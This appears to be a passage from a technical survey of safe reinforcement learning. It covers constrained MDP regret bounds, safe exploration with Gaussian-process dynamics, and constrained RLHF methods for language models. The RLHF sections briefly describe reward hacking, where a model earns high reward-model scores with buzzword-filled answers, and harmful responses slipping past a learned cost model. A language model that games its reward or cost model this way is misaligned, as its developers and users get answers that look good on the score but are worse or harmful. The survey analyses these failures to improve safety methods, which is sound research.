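If b − c0 is a fixed share of H, DOPE+ is within a factor of √S of the lower bound. Kitamura and colleagues extend the zero-violation guarantee to problems with a linear structure, where computation does not grow with the number of states. They note that it is still unknown whether a safe method can avoid dividing the √K term by the baseline's margin.

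The rates leave out large constants. Suppose OptPess-LP runs for ten million episodes of five steps each, with ten states, two actions, δ = 0.01 and a budget of 1. Suppose also that the baseline uses none of the budget and always follows the same path. Under the formulas, the algorithm must then run the baseline for about 7.9 million episodes before it tries anything else.

Liu and colleagues also consider a learner that starts without a safe policy and knows only that one with cost c0 exists. Their second algorithm keeps the total violation below a constant, regardless of the number of episodes. But in this total, episodes under the budget offset episodes over it. Yu and colleagues point out that a learner can therefore swing between the two and still record no violation. For example, this could happen with a budget of 1 and expected costs that alternate between 0 and 2.

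Other results concern only the policy the learner finally returns. According to *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Li and Yang, 2026), finding a policy within ε of the best takes about SAH³/ε² episodes if the policy may exceed the budget by ε, which is no more than the problem requires without a constraint. If the final policy must not exceed the budget at all, it takes about SAH⁵/(ε²ζ²) episodes, where ζ is the largest margin by which any policy stays under the budget. For H = 5 and ζ = 0.5, that is 100 times as many episodes.

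### Zero violation can still include disasters

The constraint V_c(π) ≤ b limits a policy's average cost over everything that might happen in an episode. Suppose an episode has 100 steps and the budget is 1. A policy with zero cost in 99% of episodes and a cost of 100 in the rest has an expected cost of exactly 1. Over 1,000 episodes, it would cause about ten disasters, none of which would count as a violation under the theorem.

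The designer can tighten this by choosing a different cost. If a crash has cost 1 and everything else has cost 0, the expected cost is at least the probability of a crash, so a budget of 0.001 limits that probability to 0.1% per episode, though not over the whole run. But the baseline's margin b − c0 is then at most 0.001, which makes the regret bounds in the table at least 1,000 times larger than with a margin of 1.

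A limit on every step is stricter because staying well under it at one step cannot make up for exceeding it at another. *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (2026) uses such limits, but the learner may still exceed them while it explores, and the theory bounds only the total excess. Step-wise limits can also be too strict. Kitamura and colleagues give the example of a drone, which can draw a lot of power for a moment as long as it does not empty its battery.

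### Learning the dynamics

Counting visits works only when the number of states is limited. A robot's position and velocity vary continuously, so model-based methods learn a function that predicts the next state from the current state and action. Small prediction errors can build up. If each prediction adds an error of 1 cm and existing errors grow by 10% per step, the predicted position is off by 57 cm after 20 steps. Actions therefore have to be safe under every model that fits the data.

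*ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) models the dynamics with Gaussian processes and considers a policy safe if its expected cost stays within the budget under the worst plausible model. It first runs the safe policies that lead through the most uncertain parts of the model, then maximises reward. The theory assumes that the reward and cost functions are known and that the learner starts with some safe policies. The theoretical bound on the number of episodes grows at least with the sixth power of episode length, so doubling the length multiplies the bound by 64 or more.

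ActSafe may earn very little reward while it explores. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) presents SOOPER, which pursues reward from the start and relies on a cautious backup policy, much as GoSafe relies on a backup controller. Before each action, SOOPER adds the cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the cost of taking the action and then switching to the backup. If the total reaches the budget, the backup takes over. With a budget of 10 and a cost so far of 4, the backup would take over if the estimate were 7 but not if it were 5. SOOPER trains its policy in a simulation that ends whenever the backup would take over, so the policy learns to avoid triggering the backup where it can safely earn more reward without it. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall, 2026) also combines GP dynamics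 with a backup policy.

The other weakness is that nobody can compute the worst plausible model exactly in most problems. In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) instead draw a finite number of random models from the GP and require the policy to meet a slightly tightened budget under each. Their algorithm, SBSRL, maximises reward subject to a minimum amount of uncertainty along the path, and stops exploring once no safe policy reaches that minimum. The safety proof requires enough samples that at least one is close to the real dynamics everywhere. For a norm bound of 5, two state variables and δ = 0.01, the formula gives at least 300 billion samples. Vignola and colleagues report that far fewer are enough in practice, but the theorem does not cover those runs.

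| Method | Proved for GP dynamics | Measured with GPs | Measured with neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ActSafe | Expected cost within budget in every episode, near-best reachable policy at the end | Simulated pendulum and cart-pole: no cost in ten episodes of exploration | Simulated navigation from camera images: far fewer violations than other methods, but not zero |
| SOOPER | Expected cost within budget in every episode, average regret falls towards zero | – | Five simulated tasks and a real race car: within budget throughout |
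| SBSRL | Expected cost within budget in every episode, near-best reachable policy at the end | Simulated pendulum and cart-pole, five runs: within budget throughout | Real race car, three runs: within budget throughout |

The methods in the last column train several neural networks and measure uncertainty by how much their predictions differ. No theorem guarantees that the real dynamics lie within the range of those predictions. For the camera tasks, ActSafe also began with 200,000 steps of data collection during which safety violations did not count. SOOPER's practical version learns the reward and the cost along with the dynamics, but its proof assumes both are known.

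The comparisons with simpler versions are more convincing than the full methods' lack of violations. ActSafe and SBSRL both exceeded the safety budget on the pendulum and cart-pole tasks when they applied it only to the average model and ignored the model's uncertainty. On the race-car task, where the car had to reach a goal behind a tyre barrier, the average-only version of SBSRL also caused more severe collisions.

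SOOPER roughly doubled the race car's reward over five runs, starting from a policy trained in a simulator. SAFE-BOCP uses its own prediction errors to correct its uncertainty estimates. *Certifiable Safe Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Control-Affine Dynamics Approximation* (2026) does the same for learned dynamics, so far only in simulation.

Wendl et al. and Vignola et al. name the same two open problems: limits that apply to individual states instead of an expected total, and learning without resets. Someone can carry a race car back to the start after each run, but a rover on Mars needs to know the way back before it moves because nobody can retrieve it.

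## Language models trained on learned reward and cost models

A chatbot developer has a version of the clinician's problem. The chatbot's responses should be helpful and harmless, but neither quality has a formula, so the developer has to learn both from people's judgements. The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which the developer trains a separate model to predict those judgements, then adjusts the language model so that its responses score well on the predictions. In MDP terms, the prompt x is the state, the response y is the action and the language model is the policy. An episode is usually one response.

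### Safe RLHF

A single overall preference mixes helpfulness with harmlessness. If someone asks how to become a serial killer, a detailed answer follows the instruction better, but a refusal is safer. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) therefore collected separate judgements of the two. Crowdworkers labelled each response as safe or unsafe, using 14 categories of harm. They then ranked responses to the same prompt twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. Their agreement rate was 69% for helpfulness and 67% for safety, compared with 62% for a single overall preference.

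The helpfulness rankings train a reward model R(x, y), using the same logistic formula as StageOpt's comparison model. The cost model C(x, y) learns from both the harmlessness rankings and the safety labels. For each pair, its training minimises

−ln Λ(C(x, y_1) − C(x, y_2)) − ln Λ(s_1 C(x, y_1)) − ln Λ(s_2 C(x, y_2))

where Λ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), y_1 is the more harmful response, and s is +1 for a response labelled unsafe and −1 for one labelled safe. The first term, like any comparison, cannot locate a safety threshold. The other two push unsafe responses above zero and safe ones below it, which makes zero the threshold.

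Ideally, every response would have a cost of at most zero. Reinforcement learning cannot easily enforce that, so Dai and colleagues limit the average instead:

maximise the average of R(x, y), subject to the average of C(x, y) ≤ −d

The limit −d was 0 in the first of three training rounds and −3 in the other two. A multiplier λ determines how much the constraint counts. Helpfulness gets a weight of 1/(1 + λ) in each update and harmlessness gets λ/(1 + λ). The multiplier then changes according to

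ln λ_new = ln λ + α λ · (average cost + d)

In the first round, λ started at 1 and α was 0.01. If the average cost stays 5 above the limit, λ rises to 1.05 after one update and passes 2 after the eleventh. It falls once the average is below the limit. Like other primal-dual methods, Safe RLHF reacts to violations instead of preventing them, and it doesn't guarantee that the final model will meet the limit either.

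Crowdworkers judged 53.08% of the starting model's responses to the evaluation prompts harmful, but only 2.45% after three rounds of training. Human evaluators also found the final model more helpful. Dai and colleagues tried seven fixed weights in place of the changing multiplier, and none balanced helpfulness and harmlessness as well.

### The limit applies to predicted harm

The 2.45% figure comes from people who read the final model's responses, whereas the constraint limits only the cost model's predictions. In the three rounds, the cost models matched the crowdworkers' safety labels on 85% to 96% of test responses.

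Suppose half of all responses are harmful and the cost model classifies 86% of each half correctly. Out of 100 responses, it predicts a cost below zero for 50, but people would call 7 of those (14%) harmful.

Training can make the cost model's errors more of a problem because it searches for responses with a high predicted reward and a low predicted cost. A harmful response can meet both criteria if the cost model fails to detect the harm. The clinician who searches for settings that look safe has the same problem. To counter it in language models, Dai and colleagues collected new labels on the latest model's responses in every round. From the second round on, researchers also attacked the model to find prompts that still produced harmful responses.

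*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) shows that predicted cost and judged harm can be only loosely connected. Its method had an average predicted cost of −3.03, close to Safe RLHF's −2.97, but it won 82.1% of harmlessness comparisons with the starting model, while Safe RLHF won 76.5%.

### A statistical test before release

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) adds a safety guarantee for the final model. Its two-step method, HC-RLHF, sets some prompts aside.

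1. It trains the model under a pessimistic limit: average cost + K × (standard deviation of the cost) ≤ τ.
2. It generates responses to the m held-out prompts and computes an upper bound on the average cost, U = (sample average) + t · s/√m. Here s is the sample standard deviation and t is the 1 − δ quantile of Student's t distribution. The method releases the model only if U ≤ τ, and otherwise returns "No Solution Found".

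Suppose τ = 0, δ = 0.1, and predicted costs have a standard deviation of 10. A model tested on 4,000 held-out prompts passes if its average predicted cost is at most −0.20. The limit during training is much stricter. With the published scaling factors and batches of 64 responses, K is 0.69, so the average must be at most −6.9. The margin is larger because evaluating a model many times during training can make it look safer than it is.

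The theorem states that the method releases a model with an average cost above τ with probability at most δ. It assumes that

- the held-out prompts are independent and come from the same distribution as the prompts in use;
- the sample average is normally distributed, which is a good approximation for large m. If costs are bounded, Hoeffding's inequality can replace this assumption.

The proof does not depend on how the model was trained. (The printed algorithm compares the average cost with 0 instead of τ, so for a negative τ it needs a small correction.)

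The guarantee covers one test, so a developer who retrains and retests after a failure has to divide δ among the attempts. "No Solution Found" also counts as safe under the theorem, but the developer may then go back to the base model, which has not passed any test.

In 30 trials on a small model, Qwen2-1.5B, with δ = 0.1, HC-RLHF never returned an unsafe model. Thirty independent successes would rule out a failure rate above 9.5% at 95% confidence, just below the 10% that δ allows. But the trials resampled the same data, so they were not fully independent. Every candidate passed the safety test, so the trials did not show whether the test would stop an unsafe model. In a separate comparison on Llama3.2-3B, with one run per limit, both methods met limits of 0, −4 and −7, but only HC-RLHF met −9 and −12.

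In all these results, "safe" means safe according to the learned cost model. GPT-4, used as an outside judge on 100 prompts, rated HC-RLHF's response less harmful than Safe RLHF's in 46 cases and more harmful in 29. If the two methods were equally good, a gap that large would still occur in about one in 15 such 100-prompt comparisons.

A further weakness is that HC-RLHF trains its cost model on rankings alone, without the two terms that use safety labels. Rankings do not determine what an average cost of zero means, so a different zero point could make a model that passes the safety test fail it. The theorem still holds because it takes the cost model as given.

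A developer could avoid both problems by using human labels instead of a cost model in the final test. If people judged 49 of 2,000 randomly chosen responses harmful, then the true rate of responses they would judge harmful on such prompts would be at most about 3.1%, with 95% confidence. This bound would still assume that future users send similar prompts, which people trying to misuse the model will not do.

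### Uncertainty in the learned scores

An ordinary reward model gives a single score with no estimate of its uncertainty. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the danger with four responses to a request for a brief, practical tip. The reward model gives a good, short answer a score of 8 and a long one full of buzzwords a score of 20. GRPO, a common training algorithm, subtracts the group's average, 9, from each score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. The short answer gets −0.15 and the long one +1.66, so training discourages the better answer.

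Pan and colleagues' reward model, UARM, predicts a range of scores for each response and gives less weight to responses with a wide range. It sets the width by conformal prediction, the approach behind SAFE-BOCP, widening the ranges on held-out data until they contain a chosen share of the actual scores, such as 90%. On three preference datasets, they report better calibration and less reward hacking, where a model gets high scores without giving better answers. However, the ranges are guaranteed to contain the chosen share of new scores only if the new responses resemble the held-out ones. Training changes the responses, and the unusual ones that UARM is meant to catch are probably the least like the held-out data.

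Another approach is to train several reward models and treat their disagreement as uncertainty. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) discusses three ways to combine their scores. The table applies them to two invented responses, each scored by four models.

| Rule | Scores 6, 7, 7, 20 | Scores 8, 8, 9, 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 10 | 8.5 |
| Minimum | 6 | 8 |
| Average − 0.1 × variance | 6.65 | 8.48 |

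The plain average ranks the first response higher because of one model's extreme score, while the two cautious rules rank the second higher. No single way of estimating the uncertainty seems to be best. *RewardUQ* (2026) compared several methods and found that the best one varied from case to case. It evaluated only the reward models and did not train any language models with them.

Being cautious about the reward makes it harder for a bad response to look helpful, but it cannot certify that a response is safe. Certifying safety requires an upper bound on the cost of each response. HC-RLHF does not provide one, because its standard deviation measures how much predicted costs vary between responses. It would be zero if the cost model gave every response the same wrong score.

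### Limiting the worst responses

As with other limits on expected cost, many harmless responses can offset a few very harmful ones. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, therefore compare the whole distribution of predicted costs with that of a reference model. Let Q(q) be the cost that a share q of responses does not exceed. Their method, RAD, requires

∫ w(q) · max(Q_ref(q) − Q_new(q), 0) dq ≥ κ

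where the weights w(q) determine which part of the distribution matters most. With equal weights, this condition can still miss a bad tail. Suppose every response from the reference model costs 0, while the new model's responses cost −12 in 90% of cases and +50 in the rest. The left-hand side is 10.8, which satisfies the paper's κ of 10, because the formula ignores any part of the distribution that gets worse. The paper's risk guarantee therefore needs the extra condition that no part does. Putting all the weight on the costliest tenth of responses would reject the new model in this example.

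In experiments with Qwen2.5-3B, the cost model classified 93% of Safe RLHF's responses as safe, compared with 88% to 97% for the seven versions of RAD. The version that reached 97% gives weight only to the responses with the highest predicted costs. GPT-4o-mini then compared responses to a different set of harmful prompts. It rated that version's response better in 28.6% of cases and Safe RLHF's better in 24.9%, a difference well within the variation between runs. For the version that scored 88%, the figures were 39.6% and 31.8% for Safe RLHF, also with large variation. A method that does better under the cost model may therefore not do better with another judge and other prompts.

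*Beyond Average Safety* (Entesari and Fazlyab, 2026) studies how to fine-tune a model for a new task while preserving its safe behaviour on a fixed set of prompts, each with a known safe response. The method uses no cost model. An example fails if the log-probability of its safe response falls by more than 0.1, a drop of about 10% in the probability itself. At most 5% of the examples may fail.

Before each step, the algorithm checks whether the ordinary update would use up the remaining margin too fast. If so, it makes the smallest correction that prevents this. With exact gradients and continuous updates, the model would satisfy the constraint throughout training. Real training takes finite steps and estimates gradients from small batches, so violations are possible, and the paper suggests a buffer to make them rarer. The constraint covers only the listed responses, so a model could keep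 their probabilities high and still produce harmful answers to other prompts.

### Safety during training

The table compares these methods with SafeOpt.

| Method | What the guarantee covers | Safe start | Smoothness assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt | Every test | Seed set | Over options |
| Safe RLHF | No guarantee | Not required | None |
| HC-RLHF | Final model's average predicted cost | Not required | None |
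| Entesari and Fazlyab | Fixed examples throughout training, with exact gradients and continuous updates | Starting model, safe by definition | Differentiable constraint |
| ZO-LBPG | Average harmlessness of every policy run | Policy with a known safety margin | Over policy parameters |

Only ZO-LBPG, the log-barrier method of Chen and colleagues, has a guarantee that covers every policy during training and allows for noisy human feedback.

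Safety during training matters less for many language models than it does when treating patients, because a harmful response hurts nobody if only a cost model processes it. Safe RLHF even relies on harmful responses, which a clinician could not collect in the same way. Its cost model learns the boundary between safe and harmful responses from examples of both, and Dai and colleagues chose a starting model that produced both. Safety during training becomes important when the model learns from live users or can take actions, and to some extent when crowdworkers have to read the responses.

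A model that refuses every request could serve as a seed, but expanding from it as SafeOpt does would require similar responses to be similarly harmful, which is not credible for text. For example, "take two tablets a day" and "take twenty tablets a day" differ by only one word. If costs range from −10 to 10 and one word can change the cost by 20, then even starting from the safest response, SafeOpt could certify only responses within half a word of it, so it could not certify any other response.

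Smoothness is more plausible for the policy as a whole. If an update moves 1% of the probability from some responses to others, the average of a cost between 0 and 1 changes by at most 0.01, whatever the responses contain. ZO-LBPG relies on this kind of smoothness and assumes a limit on how fast the probabilities change with the policy's parameters. As a result, it can certify only average costs.

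Chen and colleagues first tested the method on a small artificial problem with six states and three constraints. Over ten runs of 2,000 steps at each of two noise levels, none of its policies violated a constraint. A primal-dual method violated at least one constraint in about two thirds of its steps but came closer to the best reward. At the lower noise level, the gap was 0.08 for the primal-dual method and 0.58 for the method being tested.

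ZO-LBPG also had no violations in the language-model experiment, but the experiment did not meet the theorem's conditions. The researchers set the smoothness constant to five times the largest curvature they had measured and used empirical standard errors in place of the proved error bounds. They also allowed a failure probability of 0.1 at each of 300 steps. The theorem adds these probabilities, so its upper limit on the chance of failure over the whole run exceeds 1 and guarantees nothing. The simulated evaluators based their answers on reward and cost models from the Safe RLHF project, so this experiment, too, measured safety with a learned cost model.
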